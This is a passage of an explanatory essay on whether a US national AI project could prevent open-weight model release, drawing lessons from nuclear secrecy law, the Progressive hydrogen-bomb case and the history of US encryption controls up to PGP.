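# Could a National AI Monopoly Stop Open-Weight Release?

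## What a national AI project is and what it would have to prevent

A national AI project is a single programme, led or controlled by a government, that carries out all the frontier AI development a country allows. "Frontier" means at or near the highest general capability that any model has reached. The idea gained ground in American policy debate in 2024, mostly as a "Manhattan Project" for AI, after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Supporters' reasons include staying ahead of China, taking power away from a few companies and sharing out the profits. Another is to keep powerful models from spreading, and in particular to stop developers from publishing them as files that anyone can download.

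The United States has no such project today. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom surveyed the options in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), no other national government was publicly known to be running its own frontier AI effort either. Most of the proposals aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work.

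### Weights and open-weight release

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training starts with random numbers and adjusts them, over an enormous quantity of text, until the model predicts that text well. Nearly everything the model can do is in the weights, and the software for running them is free and standard. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap external drive. Producing that file takes a data centre weeks or months, but it can be copied in an afternoon.

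A developer that wants to keep control of a model leaves the weights on its own servers. Customers send in questions and get back answers, and the developer can refuse a request, log it, close the account or withdraw the model. A developer gives up that control with an open-weight release, which makes the model's "numerical weights and biases" public for download (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Anyone who has the weights can run the model unobserved and train it further, including training it to stop refusing requests. The developer may still keep its code and training data private, so an open-weight model need not be open source in the full sense. Many people who use an open-weight model never download it, and instead reach it through another company that hosts it on its own servers.

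Even if a developer keeps a model's weights secret, a competitor can acquire some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means asking the model many questions and training another model on the answers.

### The designs on offer

Under full nationalisation, the state owns the laboratories or absorbs their work, and private frontier training stops. Bostrom traces the picture of an American Manhattan Project racing a Chinese one to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published it in 2024. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets out the safeguards a project under direct government control would need, but doesn't recommend starting one. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that the government should seize the companies without paying their owners. Ackerman would use the Defense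 Production Act, which lets the president compel firms to accept defence contracts. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the same Act might produce a monopoly without any seizure of companies, if the government claimed so much computing hardware that outsiders had none left for a frontier training run. Whether the government could do this without the support of Congress or the courts is contested.

A public-private consortium leaves the companies in private hands and directs them with money. The best-known proposal of this kind is misleadingly called a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made it the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), published that November. The Commission advises Congress and has no power to act, though all twelve members voted for the report. It asked Congress for authority to sign multiyear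 contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for a "DX rating" for AI supplies, which puts the holder's orders ahead of other customers' orders. Even as a plan for racing, the proposal is thin. Martina and Tong (2024), reporting for Reuters, noted that the Commission stressed partnership with industry but gave no specific investment strategy. Nothing in the recommendation would forbid anyone else to train a large model or to publish one.

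Other proposals resemble a consortium and differ mainly in how closed they are. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, would model the effort on the Apollo moon programme, which was public and civilian, rather than the Manhattan Project, which was secret and military. Martell had been the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. Bostrom's own model keeps AGI development in companies whose shares people and governments around the world can buy. Bostrom takes no side on the single-company variant, in which the host government could waive antitrust rules and restrict competitors' access to advanced chips. The result would be close to a monopoly, but without state ownership.

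A narrower monopoly would cover only the largest training runs. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, sketches a central project that would do only pre-training and safety testing. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Private companies would then adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. This is meant to stop one body from controlling both the technology and every use of it.

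Forethought also mentions a licensing option, in which several private projects continue but a central body must approve the training of any significantly more capable model. Because this approval covers training rather than publication, licensing would affect open release only if it attached a condition about what happens to the weights afterwards.

### The equity proposals of 2026

In 2026 the debate in Washington turned to ownership. On 18 June Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time tax of half of each large AI company, payable in stock. The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). A seven-member commission would hold the voting shares. It would use them to block decisions that hurt the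 public, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

President Trump had already voiced interest in a looser arrangement. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) described White House talks about companies giving the government equity, with the returns perhaps going to households as a dividend. Trump told reporters, "You make them a partnership in this revolution," as quoted in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). By July, OpenAI head Sam Altman was suggesting a 5 percent government stake in each leading company, according to a Financial Times story relayed in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026).

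R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes all forms of nationalisation, and separates "hard" nationalisation, which is outright government ownership, from "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit sharing. The government's power to stop an open release would depend less on the size of its stake than on its voting rights. A 5 percent holding that pays a dividend would give it no means of stopping a release. Half the voting shares might, because publishing a model's weights is a corporate decision. This would apply only to companies above the sales threshold, so universities and young start-ups could still publish their models.

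None of these designs is in force. Congress has not created the programme the Commission asked for. The Sanders bill went to committee the day it was introduced and was still there in August, according to BillTrack50's entry for the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), and Roll Call judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The Congressional Research Service, in *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), found that the White House had released no details of its own idea as of July, and warned that companies or their shareholders might challenge the Sanders transfer as unconstitutional. The Defense Production Act, however, is already law, and the federal government has recently been taking shares in companies that make chips, quantum computers or critical minerals.

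### Why consolidation might end open release

The argument that a national project would end open release starts from the fact that few organisations can pay for the huge training run a frontier model needs. Those that publish their models do so to gain customers, reputation, or influence over what other people build. If one government programme controlled every large run, no one else could train a frontier model to release, and the programme would not have the same reasons to release its own. Forethought observes that a project with no Western competitors would have no commercial pressure even to sell access to its best systems. It would have even less reason to give them away.

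This argument is fairly persuasive within one country, but it depends on three conditions that the project would not control. Developers abroad must be unable or unwilling to train and publish a comparable model. Training runs too small for the monopoly to cover must stay harmless, even though better methods get more capability from the same amount of computing each year. And the models already in circulation must be too weak to matter.

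Chessen and Martell think the attempt "will likely fail". They point out that AI techniques have spread around the world quickly and irreversibly since 2017, when the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared. This is a good objection to keeping methods secret but a weaker one to controlling weights, because a competitor who knows exactly how to build a frontier model still needs the chips, power and money to do it. The objection therefore applies mainly to holding back large, well-funded developers in other countries, and leaves open whether a state could hold back everyone else.

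### Forethought's doubts

Forethought has made the most careful assessment of whether a single Western project is a good idea. It concludes that the answer is "very unclear", though its tentative best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good. It calls the work a rough research note and says it has not modelled the trade-offs.

The note first discusses how a single project would affect racing. It would remove competition between Western laboratories, which might otherwise cut corners on safety to get ahead, but it would also remove the benefits of that competition, such as companies scrutinising each other's systems. The effect on the race with China could go either way. Pooling all Western computing power might lengthen the American lead and leave time to slow down later, or the Chinese government might pool its own in response while bureaucracy slowed the American project.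 This second possibility complicates the question of open release, because Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open models. A Chinese crash programme might produce better open models sooner, or it might lead China to keep its weights closed too. Forethought does not address that question.

Forethought gives more weight to the risk of concentrated power. With only one project, fewer outside experts could notice and expose wrongdoing, the public would have worse access to advanced AI, and the project and the government would be harder to tell apart. In the extreme case, a small group could use the project to seize permanent control of the country. Checks and balances could help, but they would depend on policies that a government can reverse, whereas competition constrains a company whether or not anyone intends it to.

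Forethought also disputes the claim that centralisation will happen anyway. Rising training costs tend to reduce the number of projects, but only in some circumstances to one. If AGI earns revenue R and costs C to train, two equal projects splitting the market still make money as long as R/2 exceeds C. Government involvement doesn't require a single project either, since states can already work closely with several firms through defence contracting.

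The note can settle only some questions about open-weight models because it treats proliferation, the spread of a capability to people its first holder does not control, almost entirely as the theft of weights. It concludes that a single project would be harder to steal from but also a more tempting target. It hardly considers developers that publish their weights on purpose or foreign laboratories that train their own.

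To keep a leading project from growing too powerful, Forethought suggests letting other companies adapt its models, or requiring it to sell them the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better methods) of its best one. These are sensible remedies for a monopoly, but each puts capable models, and in some cases the weights themselves, into more hands. A government's aims of keeping the project accountable and preventing leaks would therefore conflict. The severity of the conflict would depend on how far the shared models were behind the frontier.

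### Four routes to the public

Weights can reach the public from four places, and a national project has a different grip on each.

The project has the most direct control over its own models, and it can decline to publish them. Their weights could still get out through theft, leaks by insiders, or any copies the project is designed to share with private companies. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan includes prepared responses to the theft of weights, which suggests that even direct government control does not eliminate the danger.

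The designs differ most in how they would affect other domestic developers. Full nationalisation would stop the large companies, a monopoly on large training runs would stop anyone above its threshold, and the Commission's contracts would stop nobody. Universities and start-ups below any threshold would continue, and a law forbidding them to publish would have to survive challenges in American courts, which have treated some computer code as speech.

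The project would have no control over foreign developers. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), together with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, reported that Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use across the American economy. Smalley names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, among the users the committees examined. The models were attractive because they were cheap, easy to customise and close to the frontier in performance, and the committees found no American open-weight model that could compete on those terms. Their first group of recommendations is to build one. Some people in the Washington debate therefore want more American open models, because the practical alternative for many businesses is a Chinese one, while others want a project that would end open release.

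A national project could affect the foreign route indirectly. The committees also found that much of the apparent Chinese progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and a project that sold no public access would leave less to extract. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan includes a division for tracking foreign progress, as well as research on how to verify an international agreement to limit AI development. Such an agreement could close the foreign route, which the project could not do alone.

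Developers cannot recall model weights they have already published, even if ordered to, because other people hold copies and can make more. A released model's raw ability stays roughly what it was at release, though users can train it further and connect it to better tools. If a national project were founded tomorrow, every open-weight model released up to that day, in any country, would already be in circulation.

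### Three kinds of success

Whether a project "works" depends on what it is supposed to achieve, and there are at least three candidates.

The strictest goal is no release, meaning that no model of a given capability ever becomes available for download from anywhere. Every route to release has to stay closed, because a single public copy would defeat this goal.

Delaying open release is a more modest goal. It gives defenders time to patch software, stockpile vaccines or learn what the model can do. The usual measure is the lag, the time between a capability's appearance in the best closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one. But the lag can grow without any delay in open release. Suppose a capability would reach closed models in January and open ones in July, a lag of six months. If a national project pools its computing power and reaches the capability the previous July, the lag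 doubles to twelve months, even though the open model still arrives on the same date. Only defenders with access to the project's model gain the extra six months. A control should therefore be judged by how much later the open version arrived than it would have otherwise, though the date it would have arrived is always an estimate.

The last candidate is release without wide use, where anyone can download the model but large companies avoid it, hosting services refuse to run it, and most people never encounter it. The value of this outcome depends on the harm in question. Low market share would not stop someone who wants help with a biological weapon, because they need only one copy and a private machine. The House committees' main comparison was with telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later had to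 pay to remove. Keeping a model out of ordinary business use would prevent most of that kind of dependence. It would also be hard to confirm, because the committees found that much of the current use is difficult to track.

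## What secrecy law did for the American atomic monopoly

The United States once held a monopoly on a dangerous technology, the atomic bomb, and tried to protect it by law. No other country had a bomb from July 1945, when the Army's Manhattan Project tested the first one, until August 1949. In 1946 Congress transferred the work to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave it control of both the material inside a bomb and information about how to make one. The two controls differed greatly in how well they worked, so the comparison with AI depends on whether model weights are more like the material or the information.

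### Owning the material, classifying the knowledge

A bomb needs fissile material, usually plutonium or uranium enriched in the isotope U-235. Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (U.S. Congress, 1946), the Atomic Energy Commission owned all such material in the country and every plant that could make it in quantity. Nobody else could possess it without permission, and moving more than trivial amounts of mined uranium required a licence. Researchers could borrow amounts too small for a weapon, and could run their own equipment if it could not produce enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. The Commission had to take material back from anyone who handled it unsafely. Forethought's narrower AI monopoly is similar in that it would centralise only the largest training runs.

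To control information, Congress created a category called Restricted Data. It covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material for power. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (U.S. Congress, 1954), which replaced the earlier law, added weapon design. Officials call Restricted Data "born classified" because it is secret from the moment it exists, even if its author has nothing to do with the government. Other information becomes classified when an official decides that it should. Quist (2002) points out in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that a private citizen could create Restricted Data and then lack the security clearance needed to possess it. Under the 1946 Act, anyone who disclosed such data with reason to believe it would harm the United States or help a foreign country faced up to ten years in prison. If they intended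 to harm the United States, a jury could recommend death.

The 1946 law controlled more than Congress first intended. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. But legislators found they could not draw a line between the two, and news of Soviet spying in early 1946 made them more cautious, so the final law covered almost everything.

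The secrecy rules have loosened since. By 1954 Congress wanted companies to build power reactors, so it had to let them see the science. The 1954 law told the Commission to declassify whatever it could publish without "undue risk" to national defence, an easier test than before. Washington also began helping other countries build reactors, and relied on safeguards to stop them diverting material to weapons. *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, now allows only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy to classify privately produced information, and requires them to do so in writing. Officials must also consider whether the information is already so widely known that classifying it would make the system less credible. According to Quist, the first decision about private information under the modern rule came in June 2001 and concerned a way of separating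 isotopes with lasers.

### How long the monopoly lasted

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, nearly three years sooner than American experts had predicted, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. Spies had helped, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos. He gave the Soviets a sketch of the American bomb with its important dimensions and told them about implosion, in which conventional explosives squeeze the nuclear material until it detonates. The historian David Holloway believes stolen secrets saved the Soviet programme months or even years, as Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) reported. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified government records, puts the saving at a year or two.

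Even with the design in hand, the Soviets had to build a reactor near Chelyabinsk to make plutonium. Weapons and Warfare, a military-history blog, attributes an eighteen-month delay in the test to trouble with plutonium production, and describes the device as identical to the Nagasaki bomb. A blog is weak evidence, but its account fits the Senate testimony of General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project. He said in 1945 that obtaining the uranium or plutonium had been the project's hardest task, harder than building the bomb. The worst leak of the period therefore brought the Soviet test forward by perhaps a year or two, and much of the remaining wait was for plutonium.

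Secrecy had its clearest success before the government took any interest in it. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to stop publishing on nuclear fission. He failed, partly because his circle could not reach an agreement with Frédéric Joliot's group in France. By 1940, however, American scientists were withholding important papers, including one which indicated that graphite would work very well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently with the American result. This success depended, though, on the German mistake and on a field small enough for a few people to organise. Withholding papers also revealed something, because a Soviet physicist noticed how little American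 journals were printing about the atomic nucleus and concluded that the work had become secret.

Britain followed the Soviet Union in 1952, then France in 1960, China in 1964, India in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Israel, which has never confirmed having the bomb, brings the total to nine. The monopoly lasted just over four years, but it looks much more successful as a way of slowing the spread of the bomb. Only nine countries have acquired it in eight decades, and *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) notes that there is no widely publicised report of a non-state group with a nuclear weapon. Treaties, alliances and many governments' lack of interest in the bomb account for some of that. Secrecy's contribution is easier to judge from a case in which it broke down.

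### Blocking speech in advance

For three decades the Commission hardly needed the courts, because people did as it asked. In 1950 *Scientific American* cut several sentences from the physicist Hans Bethe's article about the hydrogen bomb and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies gave up private research on enriching uranium with centrifuges. To stop a publisher who refused, the government would need a prior restraint, an order that blocks speech before publication. Such orders are very hard to get under American law.

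The leading case is *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), about a state law that let judges shut down scandalous newspapers. The Supreme Court struck the law down, reasoning that the main purpose of press freedom is to prevent censorship in advance. The Court left a narrow exception for wartime matters such as the sailing dates of troopships or the location of troops.

Forty years later the Nixon administration tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decision-making on Vietnam. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971) the Court held that the government had not overcome the heavy presumption against any prior restraint. The justices in the majority did not agree on what would overcome it. Justice Potter Stewart's opinion, which only one other justice joined, gave the best-known answer, that disclosure must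 "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, set out to show that nuclear secrecy was futile. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, and the magazine said that everything in it was already public. On 27 February the editors sent a copy to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the article's accuracy. The department replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The editors declined, and the government sued on 8 March. Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin blocked publication the next day. On 26 March, after offering both sides mediation, he issued a preliminary injunction to block publication until the case was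 over. His reasoning is in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979).

Experts disagreed about whether there was any secret left to protect. *The United States vs. The Progressive*, from the magazine's archive, includes a statement by scientists who said the basic concept took up eleven lines of the manuscript. They thought an independent panel might well find that many competent scientists could work it out from public documents. Bethe, testifying for the government, said the public literature did not reveal the design.

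Judge Warren agreed with Bethe. He found that public sources suggested several possible designs, but that none correctly described the type used in American weapons. Picking out the right clues took skill, and the article would spare its readers that work. Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb from the article alone, since that also takes "a large, sophisticated industrial capability" and a staff of imaginative scientists. But he saw a danger that the article might help a medium-sized country build one faster.

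Judge Warren found that sufficient. He likened the article to the troop movements in *Near* and held that it also met Stewart's test. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers because they were history, the government had shown little risk beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute had been at issue, whereas the Atomic Energy Act prohibited disclosure here. He also reasoned that a wrong ruling against the magazine would damage press freedom, which could recover, while a wrong ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation".

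This argument is serious, but it is looser than Stewart's test, which required that harm would surely and immediately follow. Warren's findings were mostly about what the article *could* do, and the harm would come only after a foreign country had spent years developing weapons. If the feared catastrophe is large enough, the same reasoning would justify blocking almost any technical publication that brought it slightly closer.

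No higher court ruled on the order against the magazine. During the appeal, a *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter with no connection to the magazine spent a week in public libraries and published an article on thermonuclear weapons. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, described this in a talk recorded by MPR (1979), and said the court order forbade any comment on whether the reporter had got it right. One Sunday in September, the *Madison Press Connection* printed a letter about the bomb by a California computer programmer. The Harvard Crimson reported that the Justice Department dropped the case the next day. The restraint had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. Morland's article ran that November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

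The injunction failed because it bound only the magazine, its staff and its agents. The government had to obtain a separate order against a student newspaper in Berkeley, and anyone else with the same information could print it until a judge told them to stop. Publication by any one of them was enough to make all the orders pointless.

### What changed once the secret was out

An article that a federal judge said contained concepts vital to the hydrogen bomb has been public since November 1979. Five countries had the bomb at the time. India claimed to have tested one in 1998, which outside experts have doubted, and North Korea claimed the same in the 2010s. The article may have helped someone, but the rapid spread that officials feared did not follow. Anyone trying to build a bomb still needed fissile material and a large weapons industry.

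Mark and Scher suggest that Restricted Data may deserve some indirect credit for the slow spread of nuclear weapons. That is plausible for information about producing nuclear material, because keeping it secret helps keep the material scarce. The current rules still presume that the critical details of production are secret, and the centrifuge companies of the 1960s gave up research that could have made enrichment easier. Secrecy about bomb design had less effect, since the Soviet Union got around it with spies and a magazine apparently did so with public sources.

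### Why weights are harder to hold than uranium

Mark and Scher compare AI chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science. The comparison works fairly well until training ends, because a rival who knows the methods still needs the chips, as the Soviets needed a reactor.

The comparison no longer holds once the training run is over, because nothing in the atomic case corresponds to the trained weights. As a finished product, weights are closer to a bomb than to a blueprint, but anyone who holds them can copy them as easily as a blueprint. Fuchs's sketch left the Soviet Union with years of industrial work to do, whereas a recipient of stolen weights would need only computers to run them. The largest models need a server with several specialised chips, but that is still far less than training requires, and cloud companies rent such servers by the hour.

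The Commission could also detect a loss by weighing its plutonium, and it could demand material back from a careless borrower. Someone who steals an AI model's weights leaves the original file in place, so there may be no shortfall to detect, and a recall would not recover every copy.

Doubt about which designs work also protects bomb secrets, but it doesn't protect model weights. A reader in 1979 could find several plausible hydrogen bomb designs in public sources and had no easy way to tell which would work. Officials still try to preserve that doubt. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data*, a leak does not automatically declassify anything, and people with access to Restricted Data may not confirm what they see in the press. The government's lawsuit undermined this policy by revealing that officials thought Morland's article was worth suppressing. Someone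 who downloads a model can run it to see what it does, without an official's confirmation.

The atomic controls that carry over best are therefore those on production. A government that owned every large cluster of AI chips would be in roughly the Commission's position with reactors and enrichment plants, and could prevent anyone else in the country from creating frontier weights. The Commission's job was easier, though. A bomb needs a minimum amount of fissile material, so the exemption for small research facilities stayed safe. The training compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, and Mark and Scher cite research pointing towards development on less specialised hardware. To keep covering the same capability, the government would have to keep lowering its threshold, which would eventually reach universities and small companies. Like the 1946 Act, the law would do little to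 stop a foreign government willing to build its own facilities.

### Proposals to classify AI research

In a September 2025 paper, Mark and Scher consider what would happen if Congress applied the Restricted Data model to AI research. To keep sensitive methods from rogue actors, agencies could classify them even if private researchers had discovered them. Publishing those methods would bring the same consequences as publishing other classified information. Mark did most of the work, supervised by Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. In a summary, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), Mark describes the paper as a starting point.

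No agency has this power now. Mark and Scher think Congress would have to grant it explicitly, because courts have become reluctant to let agencies make such important decisions on their own. They expect the First Amendment to protect academic AI research and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. An order against publication would then be a prior restraint. They assume the government would have to meet the standard in Stewart's wording. A majority of the Court never adopted that wording in 1971, so the actual standard could be stricter or looser.

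*The Progressive* would help the government only a little. It is the only case that directly addresses born-classified information, and it does not bind other courts. Mark and Scher also think a court would want hard evidence. They point out that the government had direct evidence in 1979 of what nuclear weapons do, whereas in 2025 they saw no comparable demonstration of destruction by AI.

Enforcement would be difficult even if the law survived. Prosecuting a leaker can mean revealing more secrets at trial, so officials often prefer to discipline people quietly. Mark and Scher cite Jack Teixeira, whose leak of secret military documents spread through Discord in 2023. They also argue that because people can begin AI development on personal computers, monitoring would be nearly impossible without a strong classification scheme. But the ability to start on a personal computer is at least as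 good a reason to expect the scheme to fail. The shortage of fissile material limited the damage when nuclear secrets got out, while the shortage of chips gives weaker protection against a leaked AI method that works on a small scale.

A classification law for AI would also have to define where basic science ends and dangerous technique begins, the problem that defeated McMahon's first draft. The current nuclear rules presume that mathematics and engineering, which make up most AI research, are unclassified. A law strict enough to matter would therefore have to be closer to the sweeping 1946 law than to the current rules. It would still cover only methods. Mark and Scher treat the release of weights as a separate matter for licensing, partly because they think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights.

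Classification would also hurt the national project itself. Szilard told the Senate in 1945 that strict compartmentalisation, which limited people to what their own task required them to know, had kept American scientists from realising in 1940 that they could produce enough U-235 for a bomb. British scientists, who shared information more freely, worked it out and told the Americans in 1941. Szilard disliked the secrecy rules and probably exaggerated when he claimed that, without the delay, the United States would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe. Still, a national AI project that classified its methods would risk the same kind of delay, while developers abroad could keep reading one another's papers.

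## How academics ended the government's monopoly on encryption

The nuclear secrecy laws worked alongside a shortage of uranium and plutonium. Cryptography, the study of codes and ciphers, needs only mathematics and a computer, so a government that wanted to keep strong codes to itself had to rely on secrecy and licences. In the United States, most of the secrets belonged to the National Security Agency (NSA), which deciphers other governments' communications and protects American ones. It had almost no rivals at home until the mid-1970s, partly because private demand was so low. Bobby Ray Inman, who became its director in 1977, recalled in Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014) that, apart from governments, the only early buyers of encryption were drug dealers.

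### The same idea, found twice

Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages used to need a shared secret key, which one had to get safely to the other beforehand. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way to avoid this, called public-key cryptography. Each person has a public key and a private key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it.

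They also showed how two strangers could agree on a secret over an open line. Suppose the two publicly choose the numbers 2 and 11. One secretly picks 3, raises 2 to that power and announces the remainder after dividing by 11, which is 8. The other secretly picks 4 and announces 5, found the same way. The first person then raises 5 to the power 3, the second raises 8 to the power 4, and both get a remainder of 4 after dividing by 11, which neither of them sent. An eavesdropper would have to work backwards from a remainder to a secret power. That is easy with numbers this small, but nobody knew a practical way to do it with numbers hundreds of digits long.

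In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT followed with RSA, a complete public-key system. *Scientific American* described it that August. The inventors offered their technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and they got 7,000 requests.

James Ellis, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, had already worked out equivalents of both methods by 1974 and called the approach "non-secret encryption". GCHQ did not make this public until 1997. *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner's account from the NSA's history centre, describes how insiders reacted to the academics' work. In July 1976 Ellis wrote that Diffie and Hellman had the general concept but little idea how to make it work. The two academics found a way about a month later. On 15 October an NSA official, Andrew Arenth, wrote a memo concluding that the technique was no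 longer secret.

The NSA acknowledged that Diffie and Hellman had worked without classified material, although it regarded their technique as classified. Secrecy had therefore given Britain a lead of roughly two to four years, or six counting from 1970, the date of the earliest GCHQ paper described in Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

The government lost its lead in encryption because outsiders had begun to need it too. Hellman saw computers and communications merging and expected businesses to need protection that the government would not supply. The academics also saw more uses for public-key encryption than its original British inventors had. Schneier (1998) writes in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the British did not think of using it for key management or digital signatures, because people securing a military do not face the everyday problems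 of business.

One example can't show how often outsiders rediscover secret methods. If the NSA holds a method that no outsider has found, it is still secret, so nobody can count it. Inman once claimed that the NSA had public-key cryptography a decade before Diffie and Hellman, which would make the government's lead much longer. He offered no evidence, as the computer scientist Steven Bellovin pointed out in a lecture reported in CSL's *Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography*. Rediscovering public-key cryptography was also far cheaper than a frontier training run, since it took only a few clever people and very little equipment.

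### Trying to keep researchers quiet

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, wrote to the institute, which published Hellman's papers. He warned that publishing cryptography research, or presenting it at the institute's coming symposium, might break arms export laws. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recounts that Meyer gave only a home address but turned out to work for the NSA. Inman denied that the agency had tried to suppress research, and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

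Hellman consulted Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, who found that the government had a weak legal case against him. The Atomic Energy Act made private nuclear research secret from the moment it was created, but no law did this for cryptography. The government could rely only on the arms export law, and a prosecution under it might not have survived a First Amendment challenge. Schwartz concluded that publishing was legal but warned that if a court disagreed, "we can't go to jail for you." At the symposium, Hellman presented the work of two of his graduate students because a tenured professor could better withstand a long court case. The students stood silently on stage while he spoke, and the government took no action after the symposium.

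The government had more power over inventors who wanted patents. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, to keep an encryption device secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order about a cheap voice scrambler. After protests and press coverage, the government withdrew both orders later that year.

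The NSA also tried to influence research funding. It had an understanding with the National Science Foundation that it could review proposals on cryptography, and in 1980 it told the foundation that publishing the likely results of two projects, by Adleman and Rivest, would seriously harm national security. The foundation funded both anyway, though Adleman had to let officials review any potentially classifiable results for up to sixty days before publication. The NSA had already missed its best opportunity when it approved the earlier grant that Rivest used to develop RSA. According to an internal NSA history, the reviewers didn't spot the threat because the proposal was too general.

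Inman next sought a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. According to the NSA, the bill was "dead on arrival" because Congress wanted fewer Pentagon restrictions on trade and the Carter administration was worried about academic freedom. Stanford Magazine describes the voluntary review scheme that followed as a last-ditch compromise. A nine-member study group, set up by the American Council on Education in 1980, considered compulsory review and rejected it. Under the voluntary scheme, authors could send a paper to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would explain any changes it wanted, as far as it could, and an author who disagreed could appeal to a five-member committee. Neither authors nor publishers had to comply. Davida, who sat on the study group, voted against the scheme and feared it would lead to a compulsory one.

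By 1982 the agency had handled about 46 papers. It had raised security concerns about two and resolved both with the authors, but it still worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through. Wallerstein doubted the scheme would transfer easily to other sciences, because cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and an agency with the expertise to judge them. The physicists who withheld fission papers in 1940 had a similarly small field to organise. The review scheme lasted about ten years and then, in Inman's words, "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

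### Encryption as a munition

The government had more success with exports. Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, the State Department kept a list of munitions that nobody could send abroad without a licence. Judge Charles Richey (1996) quoted the list in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*. It covered tanks and body armour, and its Category XIII included cryptographic software able to keep information secret. Congress had barred courts from reviewing decisions to list an item, although people could still bring constitutional claims.

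In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Export Administration published the rules in *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). Commerce normally exempted software that was already public, but not encryption software. "Export" included putting encryption code on a website that foreigners could reach, unless the owner took steps to block them. The export rule therefore also worked as a domestic licensing rule for anyone who wanted to publish such code online. The government said it was controlling the software's capacity to encrypt, not any ideas the software might convey.

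### PGP and the printed book

PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), an encryption program by the American software developer Philip Zimmermann, appeared in 1991 and spread online, which made the licensing system look weak. Judge Betty Fletcher noted in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) that Zimmermann became the target of a criminal investigation for publishing encryption software on the internet. An investigation could frighten him and deter others from doing the same, but it could not retrieve the copies people already had.

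PGP's source code, the human-readable form of the program, also left the country as a printed book. The government exempted printed material from its encryption controls, case by case at first and officially from 1996, according to cr.yp.to, the website of the mathematician Daniel Bernstein. Anyone abroad with a copy could scan or type in the pages and recreate the program. Officials knew this, and in the 1996 rules they reserved the option of controlling print that a machine could easily scan.

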